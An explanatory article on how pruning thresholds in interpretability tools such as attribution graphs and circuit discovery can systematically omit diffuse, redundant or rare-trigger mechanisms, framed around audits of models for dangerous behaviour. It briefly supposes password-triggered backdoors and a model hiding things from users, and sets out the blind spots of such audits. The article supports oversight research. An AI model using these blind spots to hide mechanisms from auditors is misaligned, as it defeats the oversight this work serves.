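# Selection Effects from Pruning and Thresholding in Interpretability Tools

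## How interpretability tools reduce a model to something readable

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training sets billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down what they are for. The tools make the network readable by showing only a small part of it: the largest contributions, the strongest activity, or the patterns that a second, simpler model learned. A selection effect is a systematic difference between what a tool shows and what is in the network, caused by the rule that decides what to keep. Selection effects matter most to people who inspect a model for something dangerous, because a rule that favours large and frequent mechanisms can leave out a small or rare one.

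These tools come from the field of mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's main approach as reverse engineering in three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them.

### Layers, neurons and features

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position, it passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. A layer has two parts, attention and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so the model can use what it computed at the word "Dallas" when it reaches the end of the sentence. The MLP works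 on one position at a time with a large set of neurons. Each neuron produces a single number, which scales a fixed vector that the MLP adds to the stream. The numbers a network computes on a particular input are called activations, as distinct from its weights, which are fixed by training.

Researchers found early on that networks are hard to read one neuron at a time, because many neurons respond to things with no apparent connection. One well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them.

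That explanation is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata tentatively hypothesizes that the early examples had more ordinary causes. He estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately). The estimate changes with the activation threshold, the cut-off below which a neuron or feature counts as off. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. If they are right, researchers can skip one lossy step, but not the others. *ADAG* (2026), an automated pipeline built on neurons, still keeps only those whose contribution to the output exceeds a threshold.

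Most of the work in this area uses features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, that a learned dictionary has picked out and that often matches a recognisable concept. The dictionary is a separate model, and researchers train it to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features. Sparse autoencoders do this for the activations at one place in the network, transcoders predict an MLP's output from its input, and crosscoders span several layers. The training loss has two terms:

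loss = ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (charge for active features)

Here y is the true activation, ŷ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and the difference between them is the reconstruction error. λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. A stronger penalty leaves fewer features active and usually makes the reconstruction less accurate. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained such a dictionary with 30 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

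### Circuits, and how researchers test them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. The word has drifted, and some authors apply it to almost any subgraph of a network. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) gives a common formal version. Out of the full graph G, find the smallest subgraph C that still preserves the behaviour to a minimum standard θ:

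minimise |C| subject to φ(C) ≥ θ

where φ measures how well the behaviour survives. The selection is already in the definition. A component that takes part in the behaviour, but that the subgraph can do without and still reach θ, drops out.

The standard tests all interfere with the network. In ablation, a researcher removes or overwrites a component's activity and watches what changes. In patching, the replacement value comes from a different prompt. For example, a researcher might replace a component's activity on a sentence about Dallas with its activity on a sentence about Oakland. If the model's answer changes from a Texan city to a Californian one, the component probably carries information about the state. Each patch requires a new run of the model, which takes a lot of compute over thousands of components, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

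Such tests measure two properties of a circuit. Faithfulness is how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when the researcher knocks out everything else. Completeness is whether the circuit contains all the parts that matter, which the researcher tests by removing the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. A circuit can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness if the model has another route to the same answer.

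### One prompt from start to finish

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has simply memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin. To find out, they used an attribution graph, a graph for one prompt whose edges give each active feature's contribution to later features and to the output.

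Selection starts with the choice of prompt, because a graph covers only one input. Researchers then publish results for only some of the prompts they try. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as "undoubtedly a biased sample".

Next, the dictionary encodes the activations, which loses a good deal of information. The reconstruction error stays in the graph as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to one ends there. (The graph's completeness score measures this gap as the influence-weighted share of node inputs that come from features rather than error nodes. It is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit.) Inactive features are left out entirely. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*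 (2026) states that a feature becomes a node only if its activation is above zero. But a feature's inactivity can be part of a mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them, so an ordinary graph of a confident answer omits them.

The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph records what information moved between positions but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that the answer "B" came from the tokens around option B, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

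Then comes scoring. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and the edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

that is, the source's activation times the strength of the connection. A node's influence is its share of the effect on the output, summed over all paths through the graph, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges after each node's inputs have been scaled to total one. All of this refers to one output token. A feature that prepares something for three sentences later gets no credit for it in the graph for "Austin".

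On a short prompt, every edge can be computed. On longer ones, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes search outward from the output instead. They keep a queue of the features with the highest estimated influence, compute the inputs of those first, and stop at a set number of nodes. Features that the search never reaches have no incoming edges in the graph, whatever their true role.

Pruning means deleting the nodes or edges whose score falls below a chosen limit. The default settings keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for roughly 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues picked these thresholds by hand to get graphs of a manageable size, and they call them arbitrary. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses the same thresholds as defaults on an image generator.

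A researcher labels each surviving feature by reading passages of text on which it fires, mostly the strongest cases. The researcher then groups nodes that seem to play the same role into a supernode with one heading, such as "Texas". The heading doesn't show that one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in the state. Labels can also be wrong. Arithmetic offers a rare check, because a researcher can run every two-digit sum and see exactly when a feature fires. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had written from text samples. For example, they had labelled a feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Language models can now do the labelling and grouping, though the grouping method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) ignores each feature's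 layer and position and the flow of attribution between features.

The reader finally sees a diagram with a handful of boxes, in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". The model does take this intermediate step, but direct connections from Dallas features to the Austin output also exist, and the two-step account tends to make them easy to overlook. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour such hand-picked diagrams account for, because the diagrams often omit uninteresting but necessary parts, such as features that detect that a prompt is about mathematics.

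Lindsey and colleagues then tested this explanation on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the boxes in the diagram do what their labels suggest, but they provide no evidence about the features left out of the diagram.

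### Why the tools cannot keep everything

The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long. At 235 active features per token, it would have about 2,350 feature nodes, which form about 2.8 million pairs. An edge can only go from an earlier layer to a later one and never backwards in the text, which rules out around half of the pairs and leaves more than a million. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they consider too much to interpret all at once.

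A tool that discarded nothing would only restate the network in another notation. Newer tools that do not draw graphs also discard information. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that works better largely because it drops groups of activations that give poor readouts. It also filters out output words that look spurious. These choices may well be right for most purposes, but they still require someone to decide in advance what counts as noise.

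### Selection effects and other kinds of loss

Telephone polling had the same problem when people began to give up their landlines. By 2010 a quarter of American households had no landline, and nearly half of adults aged 25 to 29 had only a mobile phone. Pew Research Center's *Assessing The Cell Phone Challenge* (2010) compared landline-only samples with samples that included mobiles and found gaps of three percentage points or more on 29 of 72 questions, even after weighting both. In three of four election surveys that year, leaving out mobiles shifted the margin four to six points towards the Republicans, according to Research Live's *Landline-only surveys favour Republicans, says Pew*.

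Selection differs from random loss, which more data can offset. If a pollster's computer deletes a random tenth of the interviews, the estimates get a little noisier, and the pollster can make up for this with more interviews. More interviews don't fix a landline poll, because they still reach only people with landlines. Selection also differs from measurement error, where the pollster reaches the right person but writes down the wrong answer.

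Interpretability tools have all of these problems. A wrong label on an arithmetic feature is measurement error, and some of the scatter in a dictionary's reconstruction is probably close to random, but not all of it is. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a request for password-stealing software disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not find out what caused the refusal. A dictionary is trained on ordinary text and reconstructs activations best on ordinary text, so its failures are concentrated on unusual inputs. The average reconstruction error alone does not show this pattern.

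### What an auditor wants to know

An auditor here is someone who examines a model for hidden or dangerous behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's main goals. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves investigators less to read.

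Selection does little harm to an auditor's report that a mechanism exists, since one real example is enough to show this, and anyone can check the example by suppressing the features and watching the output. It matters more when the auditor reports finding nothing. That is a claim about the whole model, including the parts that the tool dropped, so its value depends on how likely the tool was to show a dangerous mechanism if there was one.

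The arithmetic is simple. Let p be the auditor's suspicion beforehand and d the chance that the tool reveals the mechanism if it exists, and ignore false alarms. After a clean result the suspicion is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If a model has a 10% prior probability (p) of being dangerous and a method has a 95% chance (d) of detecting a dangerous model, finding no problems lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If d is 30%, the probability falls only to about 7%. Lindsey and colleagues judged their method to be closer to the lower detection rate. They wrote that a failure to find problems would support only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

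There is also no reason to expect d to be the same for every mechanism. It may be high for a mechanism that runs through a few strong features on the prompt under study. It could be far lower for a diffuse mechanism, whose many small effects add up to a large one, or for a redundant mechanism, where removing any one part changes little because other parts back it up. For a rare-trigger computation, which runs on only a small fraction of inputs, d is zero unless the auditor tries one of those inputs. Published successes are a poor guide to these values because they come from cases where the tools worked.

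## Diffuse, redundant and rare mechanisms, and why keeping the largest parts misses them

A tool that keeps only the highest-scoring parts of a network can miss diffuse, redundant and rare mechanisms. The reason differs for each, so the terms need exact definitions.

### Four kinds of mechanism

Suppose a mechanism has n parts, which may be neurons, features or attention heads, and a researcher measures the model's behaviour on one input with a number such as the log-probability of its answer. Let eᵢ be the drop in that number from ablating part i alone, and E the drop from ablating all n parts together.

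- The mechanism is concentrated if a few parts carry most of E. A workable test is whether some set of 20 parts or fewer produces at least 80% of E when a researcher ablates the whole set.
- It is diffuse if E is large but no small set carries much of it, for example if even the most effective 20 parts produce less than 20% of E.
- It is redundant if the single effects e₁ + … + eₙ add up to far less than E, because the other parts make up for whichever one is missing.
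- It is a rare-trigger computation if E is close to zero on all but a small fraction of inputs.

The figures of 20 parts, 20% and 80% are only conventions, and many mechanisms fall in between. Concentrated and diffuse are the ends of one scale, while redundancy and rarity can occur anywhere on it. For example, a backdoor that depends on a single neuron and responds only to a password would be concentrated and rare. A slight bias towards polite wording, built from hundreds of features, could be diffuse and still be active on every input.

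Some of these combinations have turned up in a real model. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly influence predictions together. One group of six neurons in six different layers makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Those layers contain 86,016 neurons, so the mechanism is very concentrated, but it is also redundant. The researchers removed nearly all the other neurons in those layers and measured the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones, which is zero when they match. The divergence was 0.06. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when they also removed any one of the six, but rose to 4.56 when they removed all six.

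The group containing these six neurons passed the researchers' tests on 20,339 of ten million prompts, or about one in 500. Other groups in their collection passed on far fewer. By contrast, a group that copies names from earlier in the text has little redundancy. Removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Scoring parts one at a time can't reveal redundancy. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a paper on finding circuits whose parts interact, notes that the joint effect of several parts can be larger or smaller than the sum of their individual effects, and that scores for single parts cannot tell these cases apart. The simplest redundant mechanism is an OR gate, in which either of two parts is enough to produce the output.

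### A worked example

Keeping only the largest parts can miss a diffuse mechanism even when nothing is redundant and all effects add up. Suppose two mechanisms push the model towards the same answer. Mechanism A has 17 parts that contribute 0.05 each, or 0.85 in all. Mechanism B has 150 parts that contribute 0.001 each, or 0.15 in all, which brings the total to 1.00.

A researcher could prune these 167 parts in three common ways:

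- Keep the ten largest parts (a top-k rule with k = 10). This leaves ten parts of A, worth 0.50.
- Keep every part above a fixed cut-off of 0.01. This leaves all 17 parts of A, worth 0.85.
- Rank the parts by size and keep the fewest that reach 80% of the total. This leaves 16 parts of A, worth 0.80.

All three rules remove B entirely, although it accounts for 90% of the parts and 15% of the effect. This matters if, for example, the model gives the answer only when the total passes 0.90, because A cannot reach that level without B. The pruned version would then show most of the push towards the answer but omit the contribution that determines whether the model gives it.

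The problem arises because the three rules compare individual parts, although the question is about mechanisms. Each part of A is 50 times as large as each part of B, but A as a whole is less than six times as large as B. None of the rules uses information about which parts work together.

Now suppose that B has 850 parts of the same size, so that it contributes 0.85, as much as A. The rules no longer agree:

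| Rule | Kept when B has 150 parts | Kept when B has 850 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest parts | 10 of A, none of B | 10 of A, none of B |
| Parts above 0.01 | 17 of A, none of B | 17 of A, none of B |
| 80% of the total | 16 of A, none of B | 17 of A, 510 of B |

The total is now 1.70, and 80% of it is 1.36. A supplies 0.85, so the third rule has to take the remaining 0.51 from B. This rule never discards more than 20% of the total, so a mechanism with a larger share than that cannot disappear completely. The other two rules have no such limit, and would remove all of B even if it had a million parts.

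The protection is weak for mechanisms just above the limit, though. If a mechanism has a share b of the total, and its parts are smaller than all the others, the 80% rule keeps a fraction (b − 0.2)/b of it. That is 60% for a mechanism with half the total, but only 20% for one with a quarter. The rule also leaves the reader with 527 parts to look at instead of 16. Since B's parts are all the same size, the choice of which 510 to keep is arbitrary, and the result doesn't show that they belong together.

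### Measuring how spread out a mechanism is

The participation ratio puts a number on this. For parts with scores s₁ to sₙ it is

N = (|s₁| + … + |sₙ|)² / (s₁² + … + sₙ²)

N is the effective number of parts in a mechanism, based on their scores. It equals n if all n parts have the same score, and 1 if one part has the whole score. A mechanism with one part scoring 0.80 and four scoring 0.05 each has an N of about 1.5. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) credits the measure to Bell and Dean (1970), among others. Researchers often apply it to the dimensions along which data vary, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, interprets it as the effective number of dimensions.

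The calculation gives 0.85² / (17 × 0.05²) = 17 for mechanism A and 0.15² / (150 × 0.001²) = 150 for B. B is about nine times as spread out as A, although it has less than a fifth of A's effect.

This only works if the researcher already knows which parts belong to which mechanism. For all 167 parts together, N is about 23, close to the figure for A alone. Even when B has 850 parts and half of the total effect, N for the whole set is only 67. Squaring the scores gives the large parts most of the weight, so a low N for a whole graph is not evidence that it lacks a diffuse mechanism. Measures based on entropy are more sensitive to the small scores, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* points out. In the original example, the entropy version gives 36 instead of 23, which is still far below 167.

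The participation ratio also says nothing about rarity, because it describes the scores on one input, or the average over a set of inputs.

### How averaging makes rare mechanisms look small

A graph for an ordinary prompt cannot show a computation that runs only on a rare trigger, and using many prompts does not necessarily help. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure for finding a circuit. It scores every connection on each example in a dataset, averages the scores over all examples, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more.

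Averaging over examples gives a low score to a part that is rarely active, even if its contribution is large when it is. For example, a single part that contributes 0.85, as much as the whole of mechanism A, but only on 1% of the examples, has an average score of 0.0085. That is below the cut-off of 0.01 and well below the 0.05 of each part of A, which contributes on every example. Even though this mechanism consists of a single part, the tool ranks it behind parts that contribute much less on the examples where it is active.

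Rai and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset mixes two tasks that a model handles in different ways, such as addition and questions about which object is in which box. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. The circuit found from addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. The circuit from an even mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70, so it covered both mechanisms, but its high scores did not show that there were two. With a cruder scoring method, the same mixture produced a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on the boxes. In that run, pruning had in effect dropped a mechanism that half of the examples depended on.

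The share of examples that use a mechanism also affects how well circuit discovery recovers it. In GPT-2, the researchers mixed sentences in which the model has to name the right person with sequences that it has to continue. A circuit found from the sequences alone did worse on the naming sentences than no circuit at all. When naming sentences made up 30% of the data, the circuit did 88% as well on them as a circuit built for naming alone, and at 40% it did equally well. A rare trigger would appear in a far smaller share of examples, and Rai and colleagues warn that circuit discovery may recover only part of a mechanism that few examples use.

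### How often are real mechanisms diffuse?

No one has counted how many mechanisms are diffuse, but some comparisons exist. *DifFRACT* traced features in FLUX.1, an image generator that processes the text prompt and the picture in two separate streams. Each graph explains what activates one feature in one stream. With the same 80% node threshold, graphs for text features kept a median of 493 nodes, out of about 1,010 before pruning, and graphs for image features kept a median of 310, out of about 900. The paper's explanation is that a few "heavy hitters" have most of the influence in the image stream, while influence in the text stream is spread more evenly, so it takes more nodes to reach 80%.

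The researchers applied the threshold to each stream separately because, they write, a single ranking could drop entire regions of one stream that take part in the circuit. This is the same problem as with mechanisms A and B, here in a working tool. Separate rankings are a sensible remedy when the groups are known in advance, but nobody can set one up for a mechanism they don't yet know about.

The comparison is limited to 86 features from the paper's own case studies, and the node counts include error nodes, which the method never prunes. Features accounted for 84% of what activated the text targets but only 46% of what activated the image targets, where error nodes accounted for another 30%. Image mechanisms may therefore look concentrated partly because the dictionary failed to capture their smaller pieces.

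A mechanism can also be spread across features that each cover part of a range. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break. The researchers found ten features for this, each active over a range of counts. One fires between roughly 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths narrow down the position.

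The ten features turned out to be parts of a single curve. When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. Overwriting the activity in those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. No single attention head can produce a curve like this, because each can only recombine what it receives, so many heads build it together. Five heads in the first layer give a fairly accurate estimate of the count (an R² of 0.93), and eleven heads in the first two layers raise the R² to 0.97.

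Gurnee and colleagues' main example stops 42 characters into a line. An attribution graph for it contains two of the ten features. If a threshold removed the weaker one, the reader would be left with a range of about 20 characters, although the model's estimate is finer. Even with both features, the graph for one prompt cannot show that they belong to a scale with eight more steps. The researchers call this kind of problem a "complexity tax", because the description in terms of features is true but breaks a simple object into many pieces. They also say the features were useful, since an earlier attempt to find the mechanism without them had made little progress.

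This mechanism could be described as two features on one prompt, ten features over all prompts, or one curve. Whether a mechanism counts as diffuse therefore depends on the units a researcher uses to describe it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits for the same grammatical behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of the individual numbers in an MLP's output were about 100 times as large as circuits made of the MLP's neurons.

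### Small circuits: a fact about models or about methods?

Many researchers would object that diffuse mechanisms are mostly a theoretical worry, because they keep finding small circuits that account for most of a behaviour. They have good evidence. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is") and found that about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The completeness is more impressive, because it rules out a hidden back-up that could produce the behaviour alone.

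Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, narrowed the circuit for the same behaviour to 18 neurons and one attention head in a smaller model, Pythia-1b. Replacing the circuit's activity with its average removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in its activity from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number produced 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself. The circuit worked almost as well on sentences from Wikipedia.

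Applying the same method to different models can help separate properties of the models from effects of the method. Yao and colleagues applied one procedure to snapshots from different stages of training. The models learned agreement early, at first with a diffuse set of neurons. The number of neurons needed for half of the effect then generally fell, while performance stayed about the same. The fall was uneven. In Pythia-1b, the estimates were 42, 21 and 41 neurons at steps 8,000, 18,000 and 50,000, and in two runs with sudden jumps in the training loss, the number rose sharply again.

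In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) similarly compared ordinary models with models whose weights they had forced to be mostly zero. At about equal pretraining loss, the same pruning method found circuits roughly 16 times as large in the ordinary models. A pure artefact of the method would not produce these differences, so some models and some stages of training really are more concentrated than others.

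The size of any one circuit is weaker evidence, because the method searches for small circuits and stops once it finds one that is good enough. In the worked example, a search for the smallest set that reaches 80% of the effect returns 16 of the 167 parts, or about a tenth. The proportions are similar in the pruned attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. One would expect this result whether the remaining fifth of the effect were noise or mechanism B.

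Pruning can also remove back-ups. Yao and colleagues started with 21 candidate neurons and dropped three because the circuit worked about as well without them. That is reasonable if the aim is a minimal circuit, and they do not present theirs as the complete mechanism, since a second attention head and some neurons at another position also carry information about number. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports on 16 circuits of 20 neurons each in a small model built for this kind of research. Fourteen of them reproduced at least 95% of the probability of the model's answer. But in five of the 16 cases, removing the circuit still left more than a fifth of that probability, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways.

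A short list of high-scoring parts may be unrelated to the mechanism being studied. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) looked for the components that carry a particular cue while a model explains its own decision. The top 24 recovered the effect 2.42 times as well as random ones, but the result did not replicate on a separate set of examples. The paper points out that some components matter for almost any output, so a test that picks up general importance will produce a short list whether or not those components carry the cue. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that ablating in different ways can also yield different circuits for the same model and task.

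Many scores close to zero can also add up to a large total. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a test in which the middle half of the attribution scores lay within 0.0003 of zero, while the largest reached about 1.2. It cites this as confirmation that only a small fraction of components matter. That may be true, but 4,000 components with a score of 0.0003 would together equal the largest one if they all pushed in the same direction, and the distribution of individual scores cannot rule this out.

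The choice of what to study also tilts the published cases towards small mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues advise researchers to pick behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have crisp mechanisms. Gao and colleagues tested simple tasks with two possible answers, and chose which circuits to work out by hand for their apparent simplicity. This is a good way to make progress, but the findings may not extend to other behaviours. There is convincing evidence that subject–verb agreement has a concentrated mechanism in several fully trained models, but that doesn't justify assuming the same of, say, a model's decision to hide something from its user.

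Shilov and colleagues come closest to an unselected sample, because they started from millions of varied prompts rather than a list of tasks. Groups of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of test prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. Even with the lenient requirement of a single layer, the search found no such group for about 90% of prompts. The researchers say that 10.3% is not an upper limit, because their search misses mechanisms that work across several words and finds frequent behaviours more easily than infrequent ones. The search also first keeps only the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, so it could not have found a mechanism like B on any of the ten million prompts.

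## Pruning an attribution graph by share of influence

Ameisen and colleagues prune attribution graphs with a version of the 80% rule from the worked example. Every part in that example acted on the output directly, but most features in an attribution graph act on the output through other features. The algorithm therefore ranks nodes by their influence along all paths to the output. A small graph is enough to show the whole calculation, and it also shows that "80% of the influence" is not the same as 80% of the output.

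### The calculation, step by step

An edge's weight is the source feature's activation times a virtual weight. The weight is "virtual" because no single number in the model stores it. It adds up all the direct routes from source to target, through the residual stream and through attention heads whose patterns the method holds fixed. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It replaces every edge weight with its absolute value, so a push of −2 counts as much as a push of +2.
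2. It divides the edges entering each node by their sum, so that they total 1. This gives a matrix A, in which row t and column s hold the share of t's input that comes from s.
3. It adds up all paths. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, so A holds the paths of one step, A² those of two steps, and so on. The sum is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
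4. It reads each node's influence from the output's row of B. If the graph has several possible output tokens, it averages their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

The short form in step 3 works because multiplying I + A + A² + … by (I − A) cancels everything except I. An attribution graph has no loops, so the series always ends.

An invented example graph has six nodes: a prompt token T, three features F1 to F3, an error node E and the output O.

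| Node | Inputs | Shares after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 4 from T, 1 from E | 0.80, 0.20 |
| F2 | 15 from F1, 4 from E, 1 from T | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 |
| F3 | 6 from T | 1.00 |
| O | 4 from F2, 2 from F1, 2 from E, −2 from F3 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |

The 15, for example, could be an activation of 5 times a virtual weight of 3. F1 supplies 0.20 of O's input directly. It also supplies 0.75 of F2's input, and F2 supplies 0.40 of O's, which adds 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. The other nodes work the same way:

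| Node | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence on O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| F2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| F3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The influences add up to 2.10. The first three nodes account for 72% of that and the first four for 90%, so an 80% threshold keeps T, F1, F2 and E, and drops F3.

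The algorithm then prunes the edges by repeating the calculation on the smaller graph. An edge's score is its share of the target's input times the target's influence, with the output's influence set to 1. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until their scores add up to 98% of the total. This removes the edge from T to F2, which has about 1% of the total, and leaves seven of the original ten edges.

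F3 was the only node that pushed the output down, so the pruned graph shows three nodes that support the answer and none that oppose it. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a simpler variant that sets negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values. F3 would have no influence in that variant.

### What the 80% refers to

The influences in the example add up to more than 1 because the algorithm counts the same signal at every node it passes through. The path through T, F1 and F2 counts toward the influence of all three. Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds correspond to shares of the influence on the output only "very roughly speaking".

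Keeping 80% of the total influence can remove much more than 20% of the output's input. Suppose a token reaches the output by two routes. One carries 60% of the output's input through two features in a row, and the other carries 40% through a single feature. The token scores 1.0, the two features in a row score 0.6 each, and the single feature scores 0.4, for a total of 2.6. The three highest-scoring nodes make up 85% of that total, so the 80% rule drops the single feature and the 40% of the output's input that it carries.

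When every part counted once, a mechanism with more than 20% of the total could not disappear completely. In an attribution graph, that guarantee applies to the sum of the node scores, not to the output. A feature with a 40% share would survive in a real graph, because hundreds of weaker nodes would rank below it. But the double counting still favours long chains over short side routes, including side routes made of many weak features.

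The type of dictionary affects how long the chains are. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers at once, merged these into features in the first layer. In their comparison, the average path length was 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Shorter paths reduce the double counting, but merging features may leave out something the model does. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, an interaction missing from the cross-layer graph.

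### How much pruning removes

To measure what it costs to remove about nine in ten nodes, Ameisen and colleagues treat the pruned nodes as if they were error nodes and calculate the graph's scores again. They give the results for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, using four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
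| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The ranking removes the least important nodes first. Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by about 0.0004 per node. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes 28 nodes and lowers it by about ten times as much per node. But the 181 nodes that separate the loosest setting from the default together account for 0.17 of completeness, more than the 0.12 for the next 28. The completeness score would be the same whether those 181 nodes were unrelated or parts of one diffuse mechanism.

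Completeness is also the more lenient of two scores in common use. The other is the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the fraction of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through non-error nodes. The paper uses both scores to compare four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. In the six-node graph, the replacement score equals T's influence, 0.62. Pruning F3 lowers it by 0.20 and pruning the weak edge lowers it by another 0.02, which leaves 0.40. The drop of 0.22 shows how much influence is missing, but not that most of it worked against the answer.

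Completeness and replacement scores can differ widely. On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer ones, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Completeness gives partial credit for each node whose inputs are mostly features, whereas a path counts towards the replacement score only if it contains no error nodes. In a pruned graph with a completeness score of 0.70, error-free paths may therefore carry much less than 70% of the influence from the prompt to the answer.

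### Thresholds vary between analysts

Ranking features by influence has some support, since influence predicts the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's activation does. The threshold is arbitrary, though, and other researchers have chosen different ones. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps features up to 95% of cumulative influence and then merges them into groups, typically 30 to 50 per circuit.

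The most accessible version of the method is *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its example code keeps 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. The links to its two case studies open the graphs at stricter thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. An example request on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate such graphs, uses thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.85 for edges.

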